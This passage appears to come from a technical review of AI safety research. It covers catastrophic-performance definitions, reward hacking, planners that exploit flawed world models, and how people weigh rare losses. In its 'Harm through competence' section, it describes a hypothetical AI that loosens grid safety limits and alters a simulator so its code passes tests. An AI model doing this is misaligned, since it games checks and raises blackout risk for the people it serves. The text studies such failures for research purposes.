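Someone must still decide what fraction of the drop from baseline to orthogonal value counts as a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues treat the full drop as catastrophic and leave open whether smaller drops count. The threshold is arbitrary, but unlike −500, it has the same meaning in every environment.

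The formula also fails when the baseline is below the orthogonal value. If the baseline is −5 and the orthogonal value is 0, an agent that achieves −1 has improved the outcome by 4, yet it still satisfies the inequality with $\eta=1$. Marklund and colleagues regard such cases as contrived. That may be true in most places, but a designer in a besieged city might think a future without the agent's help would be worse than an empty landscape.

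### A worked example on a grid

Marklund and colleagues calculate both reference values for a grid of 48 by 48 cells whose opposite edges join. One cell, $S^+$, is the best place to be near, and another, $S^-$, is the worst. Both are equally likely to be anywhere. The reward in cell $s$ is

$$r^*(s)=e^{-d(S^+,s)^2/50}-e^{-d(S^-,s)^2/50}$$

where $d$ is the number of steps between two cells. It is close to 1 at $S^+$, close to −1 at $S^-$ and near zero far from both.

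Marklund and colleagues start the environment close to $S^+$ to represent the results of past human work. They draw a random distance, 9.6 steps on average, and pick the starting cell at random from all cells within that distance of $S^+$. Without an agent, people keep improving the environment, so at each step the state moves one cell closer to $S^+$ with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is. The discount factor is 0.9.

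The orthogonal value is 0. To someone who knows nothing about the positions of $S^+$ and $S^-$, they are equally likely to be anywhere, so every cell has an expected reward of zero. The baseline value is about 7.8, the sum of about 4.1 for staying in the starting cell forever and about 3.7 for the expected improvement.

The split implies that deploying an agent that does nothing can be far worse than deploying no agent, a result that Marklund and colleagues do not mention. Once an agent takes over, its actions determine how the state changes. An agent that always chooses to stay put destroys nothing, but it stops all further progress. It earns 4.1, so its degree of catastrophe is 3.7/7.8, or 0.47.

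### Simple programs in Minecraft

The drop from 7.8 to 0 in the grid isn't a catastrophe in the everyday sense, but Marklund and colleagues use Minecraft to argue that a similar drop would be one in richer environments. They model the game as a cube of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block, which gives $440^{10^9}$ possible worlds.

A very simple distribution makes all of these worlds equally likely. The Python expression for it, `1/440**10**9`, has only 12 symbols, not counting the fixed opening that every such program shares. A world drawn from this distribution is a random jumble of blocks with no houses or parks. It almost certainly contains no giant spiders either, so the orthogonal value stays far above the worst case.

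Marklund and colleagues think it very unlikely that an even simpler distribution would produce something better, because a program that favours desirable cities has to describe some feature of them, and 12 symbols are too few for that. Shorter programs do exist. If each block has a number and air is 0, the nine-symbol program `0**sum(s)` gives probability 1 to a world made entirely of air and 0 to every other world. This result supports their argument, because that world no longer contains the player's city.

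An appendix gives a formal version of this reasoning. Let $C(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces a state $x$, and $C(p)$ the length of the shortest program for a distribution $p$. With $n$ different symbols in the language, and logarithms to base $n$,

$$p(x)\le n^{-\left(C(x)-C(p)-2\log C(p)-c\right)}$$

Each extra symbol needed to describe a state thus divides by $n$ the highest probability that a given simple distribution can assign to it. But the constant $c$ depends on the language, and Marklund and colleagues do not calculate it for Python, so we cannot tell from the inequality what a particular 12-symbol program can do. They also concede that one could construct a language in which the best city has the shortest description. They dismiss such languages as pathological, but leave open why simple states in ordinary languages should be undesirable.

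### The earlier version and its theorem

An earlier account by the same three researchers, published in March 2026, uses different reference values. Contemporary value, $V_0$, is what the best policy achieves when it must be chosen without information about the particular environment or the designer's preferences. Primordial value, $\overline V$, is what a highly competent agent achieves when its goal contains no information about those preferences. A safety threshold, $V^{\dagger}$, lies between the two, and performance below it counts as catastrophic.

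The main theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and maximises a proxy reward $\hat r$, an imperfect stand-in for $r^*$. It gives the minimum amount of information that the proxy must contain about $r^*$ if average performance is to reach the safety threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ge\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;d_{\text{KL}}\Big(\text{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\Big\|\,\text{Bern}\big(\overline V+\tfrac{\overline\sigma}{2}\big)\Big)$$

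The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, measured in bits. $p_{\text{att}}$ is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a knowledgeable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. $\overline\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward at the primordial level. The last factor, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different a coin that lands heads with probability $V^{\dagger}$ is from one that lands heads with probability $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$.

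The first factor reflects the need for a contingency plan. If any given outcome is attainable only one time in a million, a proxy that identifies one safe outcome is almost useless. It has to identify about a million so that the agent can probably attain at least one.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. The rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about a nearly identical one. Whether an outcome is attainable must also be unrelated to how good it is. The safety threshold must be at least $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$. A second theorem relaxes the first condition by sorting outcomes into known groups, with the same reward throughout a group and independent rewards between groups. The bound has the same form, but attainability now refers to whole groups, which usually reduces the information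 required.

Suppose $V^{\dagger}$ is 0.5, $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$ is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million. The divergence is then 2.33 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is no obstacle for a modern computer. The researchers reach a much larger figure for an AI that writes code by supposing that describing one outcome takes terabytes and that the contingency plan needs millions or billions of outcomes. But the divergence depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to describe one. For it to reach a terabyte, $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$ would have to be about $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. A random string of data may well be that unlikely to record a good future, but the conclusion that nobody could specify a safe goal depends on this substantial assumption.

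The later paper keeps two levels but changes both. Marklund and colleagues now use a simple random trajectory instead of the competent agent with an unrelated goal. They explain that the old level depended on what such an agent would manage to do. In the grid, an agent that heads for a random cell would still collect some reward on the way, because it starts near $S^+$ and needs time to get away. The orthogonal value is 0 regardless of what any agent can do.

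The baseline $V^{\emptyset}$ is also now the value of what happens when no agent is deployed, rather than the value of the best uninformed policy. The safety threshold becomes $\eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$, which the analyst can choose as freely as before. The later paper has no counterpart to the theorem, so there is no proof yet that a misspecified goal leads to $\eta$-catastrophic performance under the new definition.

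### Harm through competence

The agent in the March theorem has a perceived model with the right transition probabilities and the wrong rewards. It knows exactly what its actions will lead to, but it is like a driver who knows how often the river carries cars away and sees nothing wrong with that. Its plan is a good-faith plan because it maximises the proxy.

One example is an AI whose goal is to reduce the number of power outages and write code that passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The AI loosens the limits to reduce the number of outages, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. These changes raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An AI that wrote random code would have caused little harm, because nobody would have accepted the code.

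The driver at the ford believes that accidents are impossible, and would choose the bridge if given the correct probability. The grid AI, however, could become more dangerous if it knew more about its environment, because it would use that knowledge to find better ways of lowering the count. The March paper therefore recommends limiting how hard such an agent optimises. It proves that however little information about $r^*$ the designer can convey, some proxy combined with weak enough optimisation does better than $V_0$, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value.

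Neither paper requires an agent to have been mistaken about the odds. The definition of catastrophic performance does not mention the agent's beliefs, so a careless agent, a deceived one and one engaged in reward hacking are classified the same way if their performance is the same. In reward hacking, the proxy ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Marklund and colleagues point out that the possibility of such a reversal does not show whether the resulting policy is better or worse than deploying no agent.

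### Rare events disappear in the average

If the courier stays at home, she earns nothing and risks nothing, so her baseline value is 0. The fast route is worth 0.5 a trip on average, even though one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash that costs 5,000. By the definition, her work is therefore beneficial and not catastrophic to any degree. Staying at home would be better than the fast route only if crashes happened more often than once in 5,000 trips.

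Changing the frequency of crashes, or replacing them with a toll, produces all four combinations of average harm and catastrophic events:

| Risk or cost on the fast route | Value per trip | Worse than no courier? | Can a trip end in a catastrophic state? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Crash on one trip in 10,000 | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Toll of 0.5 | 0.5 | No | No |
| Crash on one trip in 2,500 | −1 | Yes | Yes |
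| Toll of 2 | −1 | Yes | No |

If the orthogonal value were −1 per trip, the courier who pays a toll of 2 would have a degree of catastrophe of 1, even though nothing dramatic happens to her. The third column is useful for deciding whether to deploy an agent, because it shows whether the agent will do more harm than good on average. Someone investigating a van wreck wants to know whether that particular event was a catastrophe, which requires a measure that takes the state itself into account, as a severity threshold does.

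Philosophers of risk have encountered the same distinction. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson compares the train disaster at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people, with the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in 2010. Few would call the road deaths a catastrophe, although more people died. He discusses Ralph Keeney's definition, under which, if two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one that could kill more people at once is more catastrophic. Applied to the first two rows of the table, this definition makes a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 5,000 more catastrophic than a certain loss of 0.5, although the expected loss is the same. Stefánsson notes that someone who maximises expected utility gives an outcome no special weight just because it falls below a threshold.

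Averaging over possible agents has a similar effect. Suppose a design process usually produces a helper that raises the value of the Minecraft city from 100 to 120, but sometimes produces one that razes it. The process breaks even if one helper in six razes the city. If one in seven does, the process's performance is about 103, which counts as beneficial.

All these figures depend on whoever calculates them knowing about the danger. Marklund and colleagues average over the uncertainty of the designer or some third party, deliberately not the agent's. This protects the verdict from the agent's mistakes, but not from those the designer shares. If the courier's employer has never heard of a crash either, they will calculate a performance of 1 per trip.

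## Planners that exploit errors in a learned world model

The courier's model is wrong about the route she takes, and the way she chose that route made this more likely. A planner that compares several plans picks the one with the highest predicted value, and a plan is more likely to have the highest predicted value if the model overvalues it.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose the courier can choose between ten routes, each worth 0.8 a trip. Her estimate of each has a random error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates still averages 0.95, and this rises to 1.05 with 100 routes and 1.12 with 1,000. She loses nothing by picking the route with the highest estimate, because all the routes are equally good, but it will usually earn less than she expects.

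Rare events make the problem worse. Suppose she estimates the fast route's value from a log of 1,000 trips, when one trip in 10,000 involves a crash that reduces the trip's value by 5,000. There is a 90.5% chance that the log contains no crash, in which case she values the route at 1 and takes it. If the log does contain a crash, her estimate drops to −4 or lower and she takes the slow route. Her estimate is correct on average, at 0.5, but she has only a 9.5% chance of avoiding the mistake of taking the fast route.

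Suppose there are two such fast routes, each with its own log. She takes the slow route only if both logs contain a crash, which has a probability of 0.9%. With three fast routes, the probability is below 0.1%. Each log is as accurate as before, but every extra dangerous route makes her less likely to take the slow one.

Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces it through management research, where it is also called "post-decision surprise" and the "optimizer's curse". *Valuing Winners* (2026) presents three definitions of its size. One subtracts the true value of the chosen option from its estimated value, which for the courier gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Another subtracts the true value of the best option from that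 same estimate, which gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The difference between the two results, 0.3, is her regret.

A common remedy is to re-evaluate the chosen option with fresh data. This removes the bias, but a second log of 1,000 trips still has a 90.5% chance of containing no crash.

Fresh data may also miss the actions that a planner will select. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which someone chooses a treatment level between 0 and 1, using a model fitted to randomly assigned treatments. The model is stable and calibrated, and it predicts accurately on average over random treatments, but it predicts badly at the one level that optimisation selects. The best level, $t_0$, produces an outcome of $y_{\max}$. The selected level has a predicted outcome of $(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}/2$, which is 95% of the best possible outcome if $t_0$ is 0.9, but its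 true outcome is zero.

A planner in an MDP has far more options than the courier. With 20 states and four actions in each, there are about 1.1 trillion policies that assign one fixed action to each state. The errors in their predicted values are not independent, since all the predictions come from one model, but the planner still has a great many chances to find a plan that the model overvalues.

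### Two models that disagree about which plan is better

In May 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proposed a definition of model exploitation that uses only the ranking of policies. Take two models with the same rewards but different transition probabilities, here the true model $\mathcal{M}$ and the perceived model $\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}$. The pair is exploitable if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

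$$V_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)>V_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad V_{\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}}(\pi')>V_{\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}}(\pi)$$

The courier's model meets this definition because it ranks the fast route above the slow one, by 1 to 0.8, when the slow route is actually better, by 0.8 to 0.5.

The definition adapts one from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which compares a true reward function with a proxy while keeping the transition probabilities fixed. The pair is hackable if some policy is better than another by the true reward but worse by the proxy.

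One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 under the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never ranks two plans in the wrong order, although it gives some unequal plans the same score. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

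Under these two definitions, the driver at the ford who thinks an accident is impossible has an exploitable model, while the driver who knows the odds but expects an accident to cause only a short delay has a hackable reward.

Both definitions are symmetric, so it makes no difference which model or reward is the true one. An agent that overstates a small risk and turns down a good plan therefore also counts. Skalse and colleagues regard this symmetry as the main weakness of their definition, because optimisation is unlikely to find behaviour that the proxy rates poorly; in their example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not also solve climate change.

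### Large policy sets

A model can rank every route correctly and still be exploitable if the agent may choose at random. Suppose three routes are truly worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and a courier values them at 0, 0.6 and 1. A policy that takes the best route 55% of the time and the worst route otherwise is worth 0.55 under both the true values and her estimates. She would wrongly prefer the middle route to this policy, because she values that route at 0.6 when it is worth only 0.5.

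The argument needs more work when there are several steps, because an agent that chooses at random in every state behaves differently from one that picks a complete plan at random and follows it. In a corridor, someone who tosses a coin at every step to choose a direction will wander back and forth, while someone who tosses it only once will reach one end.

Theorem 1 of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* assumes finitely many states and actions, and a policy set that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to its own. It also assumes that the two models rank the policies differently and that neither gives all of them the same value. Under these conditions, the models always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

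The proof considers small changes to the agent's action probabilities. In each model, one direction of change raises the policy's value fastest. If these directions differ, some small change improves the policy in one model and makes it worse in the other, which is a reversal. If they are the same throughout the open subset, they are the same for all policies, because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and an equation between such functions that holds on an open subset holds everywhere. The models then rank all policies identically, which the theorem rules out.

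The theorem applies to any two value functions, so it also covers the driver who misjudges both the odds and the loss. Skalse and colleagues had already proved the result for rewards alone. Their proof relies on a policy's value being a sum of rewards weighted by visits, so it doesn't carry over to transition probabilities.

The theorem still applies if the agent is restricted to sensible policies. Two such restrictions leave sets that contain open subsets, so the theorem covers both: the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best one, and the set of policies that, in every state, take one action with a probability of at least, say, 99%.

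Unavoidable reversals can still be harmless. The two policies in the proof are almost identical, so their values may differ very little. In the example with three routes, a planner that maximises predicted value takes the best route and loses nothing. If the set contains only policies whose true value is within 0.01 of the best, no reversal can lower the true value by more than 0.01. Policies that look nearly optimal in the perceived model are dangerous because their true value can be anything.

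### Translating exploitation into reward hacking

According to Proposition 3 of the same paper, every case of exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. The construction starts with two policies that the models rank in opposite orders and keeps the true transition probabilities. It then defines a new reward that is positive for whatever the worse policy does more often and negative for whatever the better policy does more often, so the worse policy scores higher.

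The result is weaker than it sounds because the construction never uses the perceived model, so it works for any two policies, as long as one is truly better. Reversing the sign of every reward would also work. A useful translation would reproduce the values that the planner believes the policies have. Such a translation exists for the courier, since with the true probabilities and no penalty for a crash, both routes have the same values as in her model.

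Conversely, an error in the reward can't always be translated into an error about transitions. Suppose the true reward is 1 for pressing a red button and 0 for pressing a blue one, wherever the agent is, and the proxy reverses this. The proxy is hackable, but no error about transitions can change the ranking of any two policies, because the rewards don't depend on where the buttons lead.

### Finite policy sets

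Rewards are easier to get right when the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward then has a proxy that ranks the policies differently but never reverses a pair, and does not value them all equally. As we gradually turn the true reward into its opposite, two policies must tie before they can swap places. The reward at the first tie is such a proxy, because it has lost a distinction between policies without reversing any. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, because otherwise every policy would tie at once.

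This guarantee does not extend to transition probabilities. The counterexample has two states, each with one action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 0. One policy always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one takes it in only one of the states. The first policy is best and the second is worst whatever the transition probabilities are. No model can rank these policies differently, so a different ranking without a reversal is impossible.

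For a planner, however, this is the safest possible case, because even a completely wrong model ranks the options correctly. The counterexample shows that the guarantee fails, but not that finite sets are dangerous. The courier is better evidence of danger, because she has only two routes and her model ranks them in the wrong order.

The researchers leave open which conditions would guarantee a safe but imperfect model in a finite set. One sufficient condition for avoiding reversals is that the model misvalues every policy by less than half the smallest nonzero difference in true value between any two policies. The courier's difference is 0.3, so her errors would have to be below 0.15 to meet this condition, but she misvalues the fast route by 0.5.

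### Small reversals and large losses

By the basic definition, a reversal that costs 0.01 and one that costs 5,000 are equally exploitable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance. Two models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about two policies and each model prefers its favourite by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$V_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)-V_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi')>\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad V_{\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}}(\pi')-V_{\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}}(\pi)>\varepsilon$$

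This removes trivial reversals, but it can also remove ruinous ones. In the courier's model, the fast route is better by 0.2, however bad a crash is. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 or more, the second condition fails and her model passes the test. The table compares four things that might be missing from her model. Each crash happens on one trip in 10,000, and a catastrophic state is again one with a reward below −500.

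| Missing from the courier's model | True loss per trip from choosing the fast route | ε-exploitable for | Catastrophic state possible? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Toll gate charging 0.21 | 0.01 | ε below 0.01 | No |
| Crash costing 5,000 | 0.3 | ε below 0.2 | Yes |
| Crash costing 50 million | 4,999.8 | ε below 0.2 | Yes |
| Crash costing 1,000 | None | No ε | Yes |

The second and third rows get the same score, although one loss is more than 16,000 times the other. In the last row, the fast route really is better despite the crashes, so there is no reversal.

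Skalse and colleagues had suggested a different tolerance, which counts a reversal only if the true values differ by more than $\varepsilon$. In the courier example, this tolerance would separate the second row from the third, because it does not depend on how strongly the courier prefers the fast route, but it would still miss the last row.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs if the proxy's best policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Harmless reversals between other policies no longer matter, because only the proxy's best policy is compared with the reference. The result of that comparison depends on which reference is chosen. For the courier whose crash costs 5,000,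 the fast route counts as a failure when the reference is the slow route, but not when the reference is staying at home.

### The safe horizon

For how many steps can an agent plan with a wrong model before a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ becomes possible? *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives the answer from Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma, which limits the error in any policy's value. A reversal by more than $\varepsilon$ in both models requires errors that add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so it cannot happen while each error is at most $\varepsilon$. For rewards between 0 and 1, this holds as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no longer than

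$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any action in any state. If $\delta$ is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the square root is 20 and the safe horizon is 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, which here gives 10.

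Within the safe horizon, the planner's regret is at most $2\varepsilon$, because the estimated values of its chosen plan and the truly best plan can each be wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. The horizon condition therefore rules out the huge losses that the definition of ε-exploitability allows.

The drawback is that the safe horizon is very short when a catastrophe is possible. Suppose a model misplaces a probability of 0.0001 and the designer tolerates reversals of up to 0.1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is about 32 steps. The courier's rewards run from −5,000 to 1, a range of 5,001, so we divide the tolerance by 5,001 before using the formula. The safe horizon drops to 1.17 steps, with a discount factor of about 0.15.

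With that discount factor, a crash on the second step counts for only 15% of its full penalty. The fast route is then worth about 0.93 even in the true model, more than the slow route. The fast route is now optimal in both models, but only because discounting removes most of the crash penalty. The courier still takes that route and crashes just as often as before.

The formula gives the best guarantee possible from $\delta$ alone, but $\delta$ is a poor guide to the size of the reversal in any particular model, because the location of the errors matters more than their size. The researchers compared pairs of models for a small MDP with an effective horizon of 10 steps, considering only policies that choose actions with the same probabilities in every state. The models in one pair differed by up to 81% of the probability, and the largest reversal was 0.66. Those in another differed by only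 64%, but the largest reversal was 4.35. The theorem's limits for the two pairs were 8.79 and 8.52.

### Agents that train inside a learned model

In a well-known early case, described in *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a part of the computer game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. They then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the agent learned to extinguish approaching fireballs, which is impossible in the real game.

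Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the imitation more random, so that its flaws were harder to exploit. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a shorter account of the work, reports that an agent trained this way survived an average of 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game; 750 counted as solving the task.

Exploitation can be hard to detect from a policy's results in the learned model. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy in a learned model of a battle game between two teams of five heroes. At first the policy won no real games. Changes to the rewards and longer training games raised its win rate to 33.7%, but with further training its real results repeatedly collapsed within a few updates, while its simulated results showed steady progress. Rewards and deaths in the simulated games correlated only weakly with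 real results (0.23 and 0.16).

The model had learned from games by other players, and it predicted the right number of destroyed towers in those games. It predicted 1.79 times the real number in the policy's own games, an error in the policy's favour. Kieto then retrained the model continuously on the policy's latest real games and penalised the policy for straying from its best version so far. The policy then won 421 of 600 real games as the radiant side. It won none as the other side, though the opposing program also won none as that side.

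This experiment fits the account of selection at the start of the section. The model was accurate where it had data, and optimisation moved the policy into regions where the model was inaccurate. But success was measured by games won, so the experiment provides no evidence about rare, severe losses.

### When the model and the policy fail together

A larger study tested what happens when an agent cannot collect its own data. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, used DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model and trains a policy on imagined experience. They compared three agents on 31 tasks, mostly in simulated robotics:

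- The Active agent acts in the environment and learns from the results.
- The Passive agent learns only from the complete record of an Active agent's experience.
- The Tandem agent also learns only from that record, but receives it in the same batches and order as the Active agent did.

The Passive and Tandem agents generally did worse than the Active agent, although the Tandem agent differed from it only in its random starting weights. In a simple maze, only the Active agent reached the goal. The median place along its final path appeared 650 times in the training data, compared with 54.5 times for the Passive agent and 37 for the Tandem agent, so those two had strayed into places where their models had little training data.

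There the errors reinforced each other. The model represented an unfamiliar place incorrectly, the policy acted on that error, and the action led somewhere even less familiar. At one point, the Passive agent's model showed it close to the goal when it was far away. Both agents also assigned high values to the start of attempts that earned little reward. This last measurement is rough because Chen and colleagues estimated each true value from a single attempt. On one robot task, even the Active agent's error was larger than the true value.

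Chen and colleagues gave the Tandem agent an exact copy of the Active agent's model at every stage of training. This removed most of the performance gap between the two agents on one task, but on another the Tandem agent still did much worse, so the model was not the only cause. In the maze, the agents had already gone off course in places their models predicted well. A policy trained on flawed imagined experience can remain bad even where the model is accurate.

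A little self-collected data largely solved the problem. Passive agents that collected 10% of their data themselves roughly matched the Active agents. So did agents that collected data only when their model's error on new attempts exceeded 1.35 times its error on the stored record, and they needed less than 6% self-collected data on average. But to correct its model this way, an agent has to go where the model is wrong, which is harmless in a simulated maze but may mean losing the car at the ford.

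### Repairing a model with preferences

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, tried to correct a model without new experience. Their method shows a judge two imagined sequences of events and asks which is more realistic. It then adjusts the model to make the preferred sequence more likely. If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a sequence $\sigma$, the predicted chance that the judge prefers $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$ is

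$$P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}}$$

The question for the judge has to be which sequence is more realistic. A judge who is asked which sequence is better at the task might prefer one where the agent reaches the exit of a maze in three steps by walking through a wall, and so reinforce the world model's error.

Each preference carries little information. A model trained from scratch on preferences needed about a million of them to match one trained on 1,000 observed transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and collects preferences about places where several versions of it disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 of these preferences raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number about randomly chosen places raised it to 93.2%. In the puzzle game Sokoban, RENEW improved the model, but preferences about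 randomly chosen places made it worse.

The judge in these experiments was a program with access to the true environment, so the results show what perfect answers can achieve. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured errors in the model and disagreement between its versions, but they did not measure how a planner performed with the repaired model.

RENEW is a poor fit for rare disasters. A judge can recognize that walking through a wall is unrealistic, but a safe crossing of the ford looks realistic because 999 in 1,000 crossings are safe. If every version of the model learned from logs without accidents, they all predict a safe crossing, so there is no reason to request a judgment about it.

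### Experiments that count accidents

A model can predict rewards well and still leave out information an agent needs to stay safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a detail that determines which action is safe. Accidents therefore need to be counted directly, because lower scores don't reliably reflect them.

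*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) studies safety filters, programs that override an agent's action when a learned model predicts that the action will end in an accident. Cao and Bansal trained a model on 1,500 trips by a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. Existing filters let the car hit an obstacle. One of them checks for disagreement between several predictions, but the predictions agreed almost everywhere, including in the slippery area, where they were all wrong in the same way.

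Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the car then observes. When the car entered the slippery area, the errors grew, and the filter became more cautious and steered the car away in time.

This works because the car's position on the slippery area differs from the prediction before the car reaches the obstacle. The driver at the ford gets no such warning, since every crossing before the accident goes as predicted. Cao and Bansal also introduced the danger by changing the environment after training, whereas the river was always dangerous.

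*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners that search by following gradients with planners that sample many possible plans, measuring safety violations and overestimated returns in a simulated navigation task. All the planners overestimated their returns by similar amounts, between 2.05 and 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and between 2.41 and 2.56 when planning 30 steps ahead. If harder optimisation finds more of the model's errors, the gradient planners should have overestimated more than the sampling planners.

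At the longer horizons, the purely gradient-based planner overestimated returns slightly more than the other planners did. A planner that combined gradients with sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone. Much of the overestimation probably arose because the researchers deliberately fitted the estimate of long-term value to the better outcomes in the data. An overestimated return alone therefore does not show that the planner exploited the model's errors.

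Both experiments count violations without measuring the damage, so a scraped bumper and a wrecked car would count the same.

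## Whether people and language models discount rare losses

Lee and colleagues' definition of an S-black swan assumes an agent that gives a rare loss no weight. Experiments can show whether anyone behaves this way, and the results depend mostly on whether people read the odds or learned them from experience.

### People who are told the odds

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked people to choose between gambles and sure amounts, in order to find the sure amount that was as good or as bad as each gamble. For a 5% chance of losing \$100, the median answer was a sure loss of \$8, although the expected loss is only \$5. For a 5% chance of winning \$100, it was a sure gain of \$14. So people overweighted the small probability in both cases. For losses, the fitted curve is

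$$w^-(p)=\frac{p^{0.69}}{\big(p^{0.69}+(1-p)^{0.69}\big)^{1/0.69}}$$

A 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%, and a 0.1% chance gets about 0.8%. The weight is higher than the true probability for chances up to about 38%.

In Lee and colleagues' insurance example, a customer can pay 15 to avoid a 1% risk of losing 1,000. With Tversky and Kahneman's loss function, the premium feels like a loss of about 24 and the loss of 1,000 feels like about 982. The decision then depends on the weight of the 1%:

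| Weight given to the 1% risk | How bad the risk feels | How bad the premium feels | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 4% (Tversky and Kahneman's curve) | 39 | 24 | Insure |
| 1% (no distortion) | 10 | 24 | Refuse |
| 0% (as in an S-black swan) | 0 | 24 | Refuse |

The customer insures only if the weight is above about 2.5%. With the fitted curve, they would pay up to about 25.

Lee and colleagues write that people overweight rare gains and underweight rare losses, but Tversky and Kahneman found that people overweight both.

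However, the smallest probability in the 1992 experiment was 1%, so the curve is extrapolated for anything rarer. In their first paper on prospect theory (1979), Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people either ignore or overweight highly unlikely events. That description allows for someone who treats a one-in-a-million chance as zero, but the curve does not.

### People who learn from samples

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who had to find them out. Fifty students read descriptions of the gambles. Another fifty saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, one for each option, and pressing a button produced a random payoff from that option. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before making one choice that counted.

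One problem offered a sure loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

Many of the second group had probably never seen the loss. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times for each option. Seven draws miss a 10% event 48% of the time, and a student who has seen only zeros from the gamble has good reason to prefer it to a sure loss of 3. If all these students took the gamble and the rest behaved like the group that read the odds, 67% would have taken it. Missing the event could therefore explain most of the rise from 36% to 72%. This is a rough estimate, because the students did not all draw seven times, and anyone who saw the loss once in seven draws saw it more often than its true rate of 10%.

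Craig Fox and Liat Hadar raised this objection in 2006. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, summarise it as the claim that sampling error explains the whole discrepancy, and argue that it doesn't fully explain underweighting. A 2018 meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices, by Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Ralph Hertwig, found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices from description and choices from experience, but that some gap remained when sampling error was almost eliminated.

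*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) reports an experiment in which people chose 100 times between a sure payoff of 0 and an option that paid 1 with 90% probability and lost 10 otherwise. After every choice they saw what both options had paid, so avoiding the risky option did not keep them from seeing its losses. They still chose the risky option 71% of the time, although it loses 0.1 a round on average.

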